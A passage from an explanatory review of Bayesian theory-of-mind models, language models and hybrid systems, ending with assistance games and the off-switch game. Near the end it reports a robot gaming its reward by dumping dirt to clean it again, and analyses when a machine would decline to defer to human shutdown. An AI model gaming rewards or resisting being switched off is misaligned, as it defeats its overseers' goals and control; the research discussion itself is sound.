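| 3b | 238 | Desire | Relationship and effort |

Chen and colleagues measured how participants' ratings changed between before and after they learned what the pair in each story did. Each of the 1,554 participants read 16 stories, and all of them lived in the United States.

People's inferences followed the predicted pattern. Readers took sharing food as stronger evidence that a pair wanted the food when their relationship was formal than when it was close. Biting the same burrito suggested intimacy, but less so if the pair badly wanted the burrito or the knife was far away. The model's correlation with the average changes in ratings was 0.991 in Study 1, 0.987 in Study 2 and 0.988 in Study 3. Noise in people's answers limited the highest possible correlations to about 0.997. Chen and colleagues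 predicted each of the 16 stories with a model fitted to the other 15. With weights fitted only to the food stories, the model's correlation in Study 3 was still 0.977.

They also tested two simpler versions. One left out discomfort, as earlier inverse-planning models had. It could infer desire and effort, but its answers hardly changed with the relationship, and it could not infer a relationship from an action. The other kept only discomfort, so it treated risky contact as a direct sign of intimacy. It could not infer desire, and it did not account for how hunger or a distant knife weakens the evidence of intimacy. In the burrito example, it would give 89% in all three cases.

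These stories are much closer to everyday life than a maze, and the system no longer depends on actions and costs chosen entirely by hand. But Chen and colleagues still chose desire, effort and intimacy as the relevant factors, and wrote the three actions that readers might see. They also did not check whether people think of the same alternatives as the language model. The study therefore tests how people weigh the possibilities, but not how they come up with them.

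### What a correlation between averages can show

The correlation of 0.99 compares averages, so it doesn't measure how well the model predicts one person's answer. In Study 1a, participants gave nearly 7,700 ratings of desire after learning what the pair did. These were reduced to 24 averages of about 320 ratings each, one average for each combination of four relationships, two levels of effort and three actions. Averaging removes the differences between stories and between people. According to the paper's supplement, the story and the condition together account for only 24% to 50% of the variation in individual answers, depending on the experiment and the question. The rest is variation among people who read the same story in the same condition.

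Averages can also hide how people reach their answers. Suppose seven in ten people who read about the burrito decide that the pair are a couple and move their rating all the way up, while the other three don't change theirs. The average moves 70% of the way, just as it would if everyone had calculated a probability and moved their rating 70% of the way. A Bayesian model could fit this average perfectly even though nobody weighed the two explanations.

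Chen and colleagues had planned to judge the models mainly by how probable they made individual answers, with the correlation as a secondary measure, but they made the correlation the main measure instead. Some of the differences on the original measure are small. In Study 1a, the full model made a participant's 16 answers about 8% more probable, on average, than the version without discomfort did. In Study 2a, it had a similar advantage over the version with only discomfort. Both differences are statistically reliable, but someone who just took shared saliva as a sign of closeness would have given much the same answers in Study 2a.

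After looking at the model's errors, Chen and colleagues also changed how it weighs the alternatives when readers infer effort or intimacy. Under their original, preregistered procedure, the full model predicted individual answers in Studies 1b and 3a no better than the version without discomfort. The change did not affect Study 1a, where the relationship influenced judgments of desire as predicted.

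The simpler versions' failures are therefore better evidence than the high correlations. They show that people's average judgments depend on desire, effort and the relationship together, so no single cue can explain them, but not that people calculate utilities for a set of actions and apply Bayes' rule. Chen and colleagues make no claim about how people come up with the alternatives or judge their features. They also never asked readers to predict what a pair would do, so their results cannot show whether a person's predictions and explanations are consistent, the test GPT-4o failed.

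## Bayesian models and language models on the same problems, and systems that combine them

Researchers have mostly tested Bayesian models on animations and language models on written stories, so the two sets of results are hard to compare. A few studies have given both kinds of model the same task. These studies also introduce hybrid systems, in which a language model supplies parts of an explicit Bayesian model that does the inference. In Chen and colleagues' hybrid model of the shared burrito, a language model rated the possible actions and a fixed formula did the rest. Hybrids differ in how much they leave to the language model, and therefore in which of its mistakes they can reproduce.

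### Sentences about a player looking for keys

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) extends BToM to sentences about beliefs with a system called LaBToM. The system uses a person's observed actions to estimate whether a sentence about that person's beliefs is likely to be true.

The experiment used a puzzle in which a player walks through a maze to reach one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, each key opens one door of its own colour, and some keys are in closed boxes. Viewers don't know which gem the player wants or what the player believes about the boxes. Ying and colleagues first had 42 people watch animations of the puzzle and write sentences about the player's beliefs at the start and at the point where the animation stopped. Another 198 people then rated some of these sentences from 1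 to 7 at several points in each animation, including some sentences from other animations that did not fit what the player was doing.

LaBToM uses a language model only for translation. A small Llama model turns "The player believes that box 3 is empty" into the formula `believes(player, formula(empty(box3)))`. Each word for belief corresponds to a minimum probability that the player assigns to the statement, which is 0.75 for "believes", 0.20 for "might" and 0.95 for "must". The translations had the right meaning 91% of the time. Accuracy fell to 42% when the model had to translate directly into comparisons of probabilities, which can express the same things but look less like English.

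The Bayesian part represents what the player might believe. Suppose there is one key and it is in one of three boxes. LaBToM divides the player's confidence into thirds, which allows ten possible beliefs, from certainty about a single box to one third on each. "The player thinks the key might be in box 3" is true of six of these beliefs. "The player thinks the key is more likely to be in box 3 than box 1" is true of four, and "The player believes the key is in box 3" is true of only one. For every combination of goal, belief and box contents, a planning program then computes how probable the player's path would be, using the softmax choice rule. The sentence's score is

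score = P(path | sentence true) / [P(path | sentence true) + P(path | sentence false)]

A path that is three times as probable if the sentence is true as if it is false gives a score of 0.75, and a path that is no evidence either way gives 0.5. The table shows how closely each model's scores correlated with people's average ratings. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it lists the best result from several ways of presenting the task.

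| Model | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| LaBToM, player cannot plan | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| LaBToM, player is never mistaken | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The version in the second row assumes that the player only tries to get physically closer to a gem. It can't explain why somebody would walk away from a gem to look in a box, so it infers almost nothing about what the player expected to find there. The version in the third row assumes that the player always knows where the keys are, and it fails for the same reason TrueBelief failed on the food-truck task.

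In one animation, the player walks away from box 3, opens box 2, finds it empty and heads back towards box 3. At first, people and LaBToM both rated it likely that the player believed box 3 was empty. Both ratings fell after the player turned back. They fell less for the claim that the player had *initially* believed this, because the earlier choice of box 2 was still slight evidence for it. GPT-4o's ratings often did not move in the same direction as people's. It also gave ratings of 0.8 or more to many sentences that people thought unlikely, which suggests that it gave too little weight to evidence against a claim.

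LaBToM had an advantage because Ying and colleagues chose its thresholds and its β to maximise the correlation with these same ratings. GPT-4o also had help, because the version in the table received a written description of the player's movements and people's ratings of the other four sentences about the same animation. In another test, which didn't use ratings as the standard, Ying and colleagues scored each of the 469 sentences people had written against its own animation and against others that used the same map. LaBToM gave the sentence a higher score with its own animation about 70% of the time. GPT-4o did so for 59% of sentences about current beliefs and 38% of those about initial beliefs. Many of LaBToM's misses were sentences that fitted both animations.

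The result is good evidence that a Bayesian model of planning explains these ratings better than GPT-4o does, but it is weaker evidence about how either would perform outside the maze. Ying and colleagues gave LaBToM the rules of the game and an exact description of each scene, and the program had to check between 120 and about 6,000 combinations of goals, beliefs and box contents. They acknowledge that this approach does not readily extend to larger sets of beliefs, a difficulty Blokpoel and colleagues had already raised about goals.

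### Writing a new model for each situation

Several of the same researchers then tried to automate the part of the work that people had done by hand. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), they describe LIRAS, a system that writes its own model from the instructions given to human participants. It works in four steps:

1. A language model that can also process images, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the instructions and writes a program describing the environment, including its objects and what each action does.
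2. It writes a description of the agent, which lists what the agent might want or believe, what it can see, and what its actions might cost.
3. It converts each frame of the animation into the same symbols, one grid square at a time. A program then works out the agent's actions from the changes between frames.
4. A planner computes how probable those actions would be under each possible mental state, and Bayes' rule gives the answer.

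The language model therefore writes the theory but never estimates how likely an action is.

The tests included the food trucks and a task in which an astronaut crosses several kinds of terrain to reach a space station, sometimes collecting packages on the way. People judged how tiring each terrain was for the astronaut and how much the astronaut wanted each package. The other tests used keys and gems, with variations in the rules. The table gives correlations with people's average judgments. In the column headed "No Bayesian step", Gemini received the model that LIRAS had written but answered the question itself.

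| Task | LIRAS | No Bayesian step | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 | −0.03 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Astronaut, value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| Astronaut, cost of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 | −0.17 |
| Keys, usual rules | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Keys, two needed for each door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
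| Keys, reusable | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Keys, door of a different colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Keys, player and assistant | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

The second column is the most informative comparison because Gemini received the same description of the situation in both conditions. It could write down how the agent's beliefs and desires should lead to actions, but it could not reliably infer those beliefs and desires from the actions. Muchovej and colleagues had found a similar gap in GPT-4o, whose predictions of what people would do did not match its explanations of what they had done.

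OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did much better than GPT-4o. LIRAS clearly beat o3 on the food trucks and on the value of the packages, but the two were about level on most of the other tasks. On the five key puzzles, the average correlation with participants' judgments was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.72 for o3 and 0.76 for LIRAS. The last two figures leave little room for improvement, since the judgments of one half of the participants correlated with those of the other half at only 0.73 to 0.80.

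The reusable keys are the main exception, and one example shows why they are hard. A player walks towards a blue key in the top right of the maze. Under the usual rules, people think the player probably wants gem B, because for any other gem the player would have gone to a nearer blue key on the left. If keys are reusable, the key at the top right also opens the way to gem A, so people consider A and B about equally likely. LIRAS made the same adjustment. OpenAI's o3 did the opposite, rating A and B as similarly likely under the usual rules and favouring B when keys were reusable. The rule change is effectively a perturbation, since one sentence in the instructions changes the right answer while the animation stays the same.

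LIRAS needs unusually complete instructions. Ying and colleagues gave it the text that participants had read, plus a list of the agent's possible actions and the size of the grid, and the system rewrote its program until it ran. The instructions must also include facts that people can infer, such as that a student doesn't walk through buildings. LIRAS processes images square by square, so it can't yet handle ordinary video.

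### Goals in an apartment

LaBToM and LIRAS are designed to reproduce people's judgments, including their uncertainty, while other hybrids are designed to give correct answers. Several of these use MMToM-QA, a set of questions that Chuanyang Jin and colleagues, including Tenenbaum and Ullman, published in 2024. Each question uses video, text or both to describe a person searching for something in an apartment. Somebody who opens the fridge and moves on probably didn't want anything in it, so answering requires keeping track of where everything is and what the person has already seen.

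Jin and colleagues also built BIP-ALM, a hybrid system for answering these questions. Its Bayesian model has a fixed structure, and a language model they trained for the task estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each candidate goal and belief. BIP-ALM therefore doesn't need a planner to compute the best route to every object, but researchers must still specify which mental states matter.

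LAIP, the system presented in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), uses the language model for more of the process by having it propose the hypotheses as well. The language model then estimates, separately for each hypothesis, how likely the person would be to take each possible action, and an ordinary program applies Bayes' rule to these estimates.

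The first test of LAIP used a simplified version of the food-truck problem. An agent starts in a room from which it can see an open Chinese restaurant. It walks on until it can see whether a Japanese restaurant is open, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the agent probably likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. If the Japanese restaurant was open, the agent's decision to turn back makes this ranking very unlikely.

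LAIP, using GPT-4o, gave the ranking a probability of 48% when the Japanese restaurant was closed and 0.3% when it was open. GPT-4o alone gave it 1.2% and 1.9%, so its estimate hardly changed. Two other methods, which had GPT-4o reflect at each step, assigned increasing probability to the agent preferring Chinese food, which it finally ate.

Gelpí and colleagues ran a second experiment, with ten paths and seven language models, to find out where the improvement came from. They compared each system's answers with those of a Bayesian observer that did not use a language model. When a program applied Bayes' rule to the language model's estimates, the answers were significantly correlated with the observer's for all seven models. When the language model had to apply Bayes' rule itself, the correlation was significant for only three. When the language model judged the agent's preferences directly,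 with or without an instruction to think step by step, the correlation was not significant for any model.

GPT-4o performed almost equally well whether it or the program did the last calculation, so doing the arithmetic separately mainly helps weaker models. GPT-4o improved because it had to consider each hypothesis in turn. With the program's help, its answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the Bayesian observer's. Gelpí and colleagues infer that people would probably agree with GPT-4o too, since people's answers matched BToM's in the original food-truck experiment, but they did not give their own task to people.

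They also tried LAIP on the 300 questions about goals in MMToM-QA. The table shows the percentage of questions that people, GPT-4 and the two hybrids answered correctly, by question type.

| Questions about goals | People | GPT-4 | BIP-ALM | LAIP with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | 85.8 | 48.0 | 77.3 | 78.4 |
| False belief | 76.7 | 42.7 | 68.0 | 46.6 |
| Updated belief | 65.0 | 2.7 | 30.7 | 80.4 |
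| Future actions | 68.3 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 64.3 |
| **All** | 74.0 | 34.0 | 61.7 | 67.5 |

LAIP's overall lead over BIP-ALM comes entirely from the questions about updated beliefs, which GPT-4 almost always got wrong. On the other three kinds of question, LAIP averaged 63% and BIP-ALM 72%. When the person had a false belief, LAIP did only slightly better than GPT-4 alone and far worse than people, so adding Bayes' rule evidently doesn't guarantee good reasoning in these cases.

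In a last example, LAIP works without a fixed list of actions. Carol is planning a birthday party for her colleague Alice and wants to know what food Alice likes. She sees Alice choose four meals, three of which don't match Alice's tastes because she was ill or her favourite foods weren't available. GPT-4o alone put 62% of the probability on preferences such as plain food. LAIP gave two true hypotheses a combined probability of 37%, compared with GPT-4o's 5%. LAIP could discount the three meals because it had estimated what someone who loved Thai food would have done in the same circumstances. This was a single made-up scenario, with Alice's choices supplied by another language model, so it illustrates the method but isn't much evidence for it.

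### AutoToM

BIP-ALM and LAIP have a fixed idea of which mental variables to infer. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, describe a system that also chooses the variables, so that it can answer questions about beliefs, goals or beliefs about beliefs without anyone redesigning it. It uses a language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, as follows:

1. The language model identifies what the question asks about and extracts what the story states, including the situation and what people do or say.
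2. It proposes a small Bayesian model of the last moment in the story, with only the mental variables that seem necessary.
3. It suggests a few hypotheses for each variable, for example that somebody did or did not see an event. AutoToM discards hypotheses that look very unlikely.
4. The language model estimates each conditional probability in the model, such as how likely someone in this situation would be to see the object, or how likely someone with this belief and goal would be to act this way.
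5. AutoToM multiplies these probabilities and adds up the results over the variables that the question doesn't ask about. This step, called marginalising, leaves a probability for each answer.
6. AutoToM tries adding other variables and keeps the one that most improves the model's utility. If no addition helps and the utility is still too low, it includes the previous moment in the story and tries again.

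The utility of a model is

U = −H − 0.02 × n

where n is the number of mental variables. H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty calculated as −Σ p ln p over the possible answers. It is zero when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. A larger model is therefore worth using only if it makes the answer more certain. AutoToM stops adding earlier moments once the utility reaches −0.693.

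In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey sneaks in and damages them, and Kavya starts making a bouquet with them. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM begins with the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes. The story doesn't say whether she noticed the damage, so the two answers come out equally likely. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet to the model.

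| Variables | Probability she thinks the roses are fresh | Entropy | Cost of size | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, observation, belief | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.04 | −0.733 |
| The same, plus action and goal | 0.97 | 0.135 | 0.06 | −0.195 |

The story gives the state and the action, so they don't add to the cost. The new variables make the answer much clearer, because someone who wanted a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses that she knew a monkey had chewed. This is a small example of inverse planning, except that the language model, rather than a planner, judges how likely the action is.

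Zhang and colleagues compared AutoToM with other systems on five sets of questions. BigToM, ToMi and HiToM use written stories. MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM use both video and text, and MuMA-ToM's questions concern several people. For these two sets, every system received the same written version of the video. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | HiToM | Average |
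|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.0 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 71.9 | 86.3 | 50.8 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 49.7 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 69.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 73.1 | 86.9 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 78.0 | 82.8 | 54.0 | 82.6 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 88.3 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 82.4 |

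AutoToM improved GPT-4o's average by 19 points. On every set except MMToM-QA, however, at least one of the three reasoning models (DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) matched or slightly beat AutoToM, though no single model did so on more than two sets. AutoToM was the most consistent system across the five sets, but most of its advantage over the best reasoning models came from MMToM-QA. Without that set, its lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking falls from 8 points to 3.

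Jin and Tianmin Shu, who worked on AutoToM, had also helped build MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. This doesn't invalidate the results, but inverse-planning models are likely to do well on tests built by supporters of the method. Most of AutoToM's lead over o3-mini on MMToM-QA comes from questions about goals, where AutoToM scored 69%, o3-mini 41% and people 74%. On questions about beliefs, AutoToM scored 97% and o3-mini 89%.

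The BigToM results show more clearly what the Bayesian step adds to GPT-4o. On questions that require reasoning forwards, from what a character saw to a belief or an action, GPT-4o scored 92% with or without AutoToM. On questions that require reasoning backwards from an action to a belief, like the one about Kavya, AutoToM raised its score from 63% to 76%. This is the kind of inference that inverse planning should improve. But o3-mini scored 77% and DeepSeek R1 79% on the same questions, so extended reasoning can produce about the same improvement without an explicit Bayesian model.

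AutoToM also avoids a bias that affects some other methods. It got 79% of the backward questions right when the character had a false belief and 73% when the character had a true one. SimToM, which instructs a language model to take the character's perspective, got 75% and 25%. The instruction may have encouraged the model to treat characters as mistaken, as extra reasoning effort did for o3-mini in Kim and colleagues' tests.

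Zhang and colleagues also compared AutoToM's uncertainty with people's, using two of Baker and colleagues' experiments and written captions of the animations. In the maze task, where the agent can see everything, AutoToM's correlation with people's judgments was 0.93, slightly below 0.97 for o3-mini and 0.95 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. In the food-truck task, where the student might be mistaken, AutoToM's correlation was 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs, compared with 0.58 and 0.60 for the best reasoning model. LIRAS had shown a similar advantage over o3 on the food-truck task.

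However, AutoToM needs good captions. In the LIRAS study, Ying and colleagues tried it with captions written by Gemini and GPT-4o, but these were so often wrong or incomplete that AutoToM's answers were unreliable.

### Whether hybrids avoid the language model's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues present AutoToM as more robust than a language model alone. A story's familiarity doesn't affect Bayes' rule itself, but it could affect the estimates to which AutoToM applies the rule. Those estimates come from GPT-4o, and sceptics had found that models in the same family made errors on altered versions of familiar stories. The hybrid systems differ in how much they are exposed to this risk.

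| System | What the language model supplies | What other programs compute |
|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | Translation of the sentence | Planning, action probabilities, Bayes' rule |
| LIRAS | Rules, possible mental states, reading of the images | Planning, action probabilities, Bayes' rule |
| LAIP | Hypotheses, action probabilities | Bayes' rule |
| AutoToM | Variables, hypotheses, every probability | Bayes' rule, choice among models |

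Take Ullman's transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". AutoToM would have to ask the language model how likely Sam is to notice the popcorn. Suppose that if she notices it, there is a 95% chance that she believes the bag holds popcorn, and if she doesn't, a 5% chance. If the language model correctly thinks that she will almost certainly notice, and puts this at 0.9, the probability that she believes "popcorn" is

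0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

If it estimates this at 0.3, the result is 0.32 and AutoToM will answer "chocolate". The arithmetic is correct both times. If the estimate is even lower, AutoToM may discard the hypothesis that she noticed the popcorn before it evaluates any of her actions.

Splitting the problem up could still help. Asking directly whether Sam would see the popcorn draws attention to the step that GPT-4 tended to miss, and Pi and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually answered correctly when the story stated the result of that step. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Gelpí and colleagues tested Ullman's alterations, so their experiments do not show whether GPT-4o can reliably work out that result itself.

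One of AutoToM's errors suggests that the problem is real. Kofi, a chef, puts peanut butter in a soup, an apprentice replaces it with tomato paste, and Kofi goes on cooking. AutoToM inferred that Kofi believed the soup contained tomato paste, because the language model had assumed that he saw it. The story is structured almost like the one about Noor and the oat milk, which AutoToM answered correctly with 90% confidence. A user could find the mistake by reading the variables AutoToM had filled in, and AutoToM changed its answer after the user pointed out that Kofi might not have seen the tomato paste. This is an advantage over a language model that gives only an answer, but the user had to judge what Kofi would notice.

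The rule for choosing variables would not have caught the error either, because entropy measures how confident AutoToM is, not whether it is right. If the estimates in the florist story had given a 97% probability that Kavya thought the roses were damaged, the utility would still have been −0.195. The threshold is also quite low. For a question with two possible answers and a model with two mental variables, AutoToM stops looking at earlier events once it is about 64% sure.

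The rule worked fairly well on these benchmarks. Without the option of adding variables, AutoToM's average fell from 82.4% to 77.5%. When it considered every moment in the story, its average was 77.9% and the language model had to process nearly twice as much text. Gains in confidence therefore often came with gains in accuracy. But nearly all such questions have a definite answer, which favours a method that searches for one. When Ullman's Sam can't read the label on an opaque bag, the correct response is to remain uncertain about what she believes is inside. A system that selects models for their confidence could go wrong by adding variables until one answer looks more likely.

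LaBToM and LIRAS are less exposed to these problems because a planner calculates how likely each action is, but they need a small world with clear rules. AutoToM can handle a story about roses or soup because a language model fills in what roses and soup are like, so it depends on how well the language model does this.

The comparisons with language models are also dated. The reasoning models in Zhang and colleagues' main table came out around the beginning of 2025, and none of the four studies tested GPT-5 or anything later. On the key puzzles, o3 closed most of the gap between GPT-4o and LIRAS, and de Haan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude could handle most of the kinds of alteration that GPT-3.5 had failed on. Newer language models may therefore have caught up with these hybrids, but they would also make better components for hybrids. Since AutoToM raised GPT-4o's score by 19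 points, the fair comparison is between a new model alone and a hybrid built on the same model.

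## Why an assistant must infer goals and beliefs

The systems compared so far only had to answer questions about people. A machine that helps somebody has to act on its answers, so a wrong inference can waste that person's time or money, or do worse harm. Its designers could avoid the inference by writing down the goal themselves, but people are bad at this. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best strategy is to dump the dirt it has collected and clean it up again. The paper argues that a machine should instead start out uncertain about what the person wants and learn it from what the person does.

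Computer scientists already had methods for inferring goals from behaviour, called inverse reinforcement learning, which are closely related to inverse planning. But a robot that adopted the goals it inferred might get coffee for itself instead of for the person. These methods also assume that people act as if they were alone. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, rather than silently make a cup as fast as possible.

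### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deal with both problems by treating the person and the machine as partners in a game, now usually called an assistance game. Its main parts are:

- the state of the world, s, which both players can see;
- the actions of the person, a_H, and of the machine, a_R;
- the person's goal, θ, which only the person knows, although both players know how likely each goal was beforehand;
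- a reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive.

The machine's reward depends on a goal it doesn't know, so it can get more reward by learning the goal, and the person benefits from revealing it. To infer the goal from the person's actions, the machine needs a model of how people act on their goals, often the softmax choice rule, so every assistance game contains an inverse-planning problem.

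In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A person acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot initially considered all values of θ equally likely, it would then estimate θ at 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. By making one of each, the person loses 0.02 but shows that they value the two about equally. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

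### When to ask and when to act

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a simpler game to explain why uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people stop it. A robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, could be positive or negative. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. A rational person who knows U will allow the action only if U is positive, so

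value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over what the robot considers possible. The right side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better. For example, if there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 1 and a 20% chance that it does 2 units of harm, acting immediately is worth 0.4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8, because the person will block the action if it is harmful.

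The argument fails if the robot is certain that the action is good, because it can't learn anything from the person's decision. The argument can also fail if the person makes mistakes. In the example, if the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 0.8 − 1.2e, so acting without asking is better once e exceeds a third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and conclude that it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are not fully rational, a machine will defer to them only if it is uncertain. A machine that is certain but wrong therefore has no reason to defer, although this is when people most need to be able to stop it.

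The argument also assumes that asking is free. In the example, an interruption that cost the person more than 0.4 would outweigh the benefit.

Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that an assistant has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. Old code does little harm on the new system, but new code crashes the old one. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user has to decide without knowing which version it is for, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff is 1.75. The problem disappears if either can tell the other everything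 they know, but the paper proves that letting them exchange only a little information can make the best assistant defer less often.

### Tea or coffee

In the original assistance game, the person knows the state of the world, but real users are often mistaken about it. Suppose someone swaps the tea and the coffee while the user is out. The user comes back and opens the cabinet that now holds coffee. Before this, the assistant considered the user equally likely to want tea or coffee. Like Sally in the earlier example, the user goes where they believe the drink they want is with probability 0.88.

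An assistant that assumes the user knows about the swap puts a probability of 0.88 on coffee, so it hands over the coffee. Another assistant gives a probability of 0.9 to the user still having the old belief. The probability that the user would open this cabinet is then

- if they want tea: 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.80
- if they want coffee: 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.20

This assistant puts a probability of 0.80 on tea, so it should fetch the tea from the other cabinet or mention the swap. The two assistants differ only in what they assume the user believes.

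The assumption also affects whether an assistant asks which drink the user wants. Suppose that the right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth −1, and asking first reduces that value by 0.3, so that asking is worth 0.7. The first assistant expects handing over the coffee to be worth 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, so it doesn't ask. The second expects its best guess to be worth only about 0.6, so it asks. Because the first assistant ignores the user's possible mistake, it guesses wrong and is too confident in its guess to check.

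The same thing can happen with software. In an example from *BASIS* (2026), a programmer sees an error about a missing module and asks for something that would not fix it, because the program is running in the wrong environment.

Young children may take false beliefs into account when they help. Buttelmann (2017), in *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures*, describes an experiment in which a man put a toy in one of two boxes. An assistant moved it to the other box, either while he watched or while he was away, and locked both boxes. The man then tried to open the first box, which was now empty. If he had missed the move, 18-month-olds more often opened the box with the toy in it. If he had watched, they more often went to the empty box, as if he wanted that box for some other reason. According to *Actions do not speak louder than words*, later studies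 have at least partly replicated this result, but the children may have been responding to the man's goal without tracking his belief.

### Learning from mistaken and tempted people

An assistant that learns someone's tastes from their habits can make the first kitchen assistant's mistake repeatedly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that infers preferences together with false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation. The people it observes walk around a small neighbourhood looking for somewhere to eat. They may be wrong about which restaurants are open, and they value a reward that is d steps away at only

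1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value, where k measures their impatience. This is called hyperbolic discounting, and it makes people change their minds when a temptation is close. For example, with k = 1 and steps of one day, someone would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30.

One person in these scenarios sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another takes a longer route and reaches the café. The detour might be a way to avoid the doughnut shop. But if a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the person may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. In that case, the noodle shop is their favourite restaurant, even though they didn't eat there. The model covers both explanations. When 71 people wrote their own explanations of one path or the other, the three most common kinds were also the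 three that scored highest in the model.

In another experiment, 50 people saw somebody choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. Counting the visits would suggest a preference for doughnuts. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of participants thought so too. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this may not have been a majority, but many participants didn't just count visits.

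People's uncertainty can also make their preferences easier to infer. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 20% reveals more about how much they hate getting wet than someone who takes one in a downpour. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves a result of this kind, though only for single yes-or-no decisions.

### Following ambiguous instructions

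People can also say what they want, but they usually leave something out. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, present a hybrid system called CLIPS that interprets instructions in the light of what the speaker is doing. They tested it on a two-player version of the keys-and-gems puzzle. If a player asks for "the red key" and there are three, the right one depends on which gem the player is after. CLIPS works as follows:

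1. For each possible goal, it computes a plan for both players, since people who give instructions expect the assistant to do its share.
2. A language model estimates how likely the player would be to give this instruction under each plan.
3. Bayes' rule combines these estimates with the player's movements to give a probability for each goal.
4. CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the possible goals.

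CLIPS does not count its own actions as evidence. If it did, it might infer from its own inaction that the player wants a gem they can get without help. The last step lets it help before it is sure of the goal. When a player asked it to unlock the red door and there were two red doors, it unlocked the one that led to both gems the player might want.

The table shows the results on 30 puzzles. GPT-4V is a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

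| | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right | Correlation with people's goal judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| CLIPS, instruction only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| CLIPS, movements only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Language model, literal reading | | 0.65 | |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

Combining words and actions clearly helped. In a simulated household, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from instructions alone and 0.25 from movements alone. The comparison with GPT-4V is less informative, because GPT-4V is an old model and was given only the last frame of each animation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also designed the puzzles to require this kind of interpretation, and the possible goals were limited to four gems or up to 12 household tasks. CLIPS assumes that the player knows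 where everything is, so it would hand over the coffee in the kitchen example.

### More goals, faster inference and false beliefs

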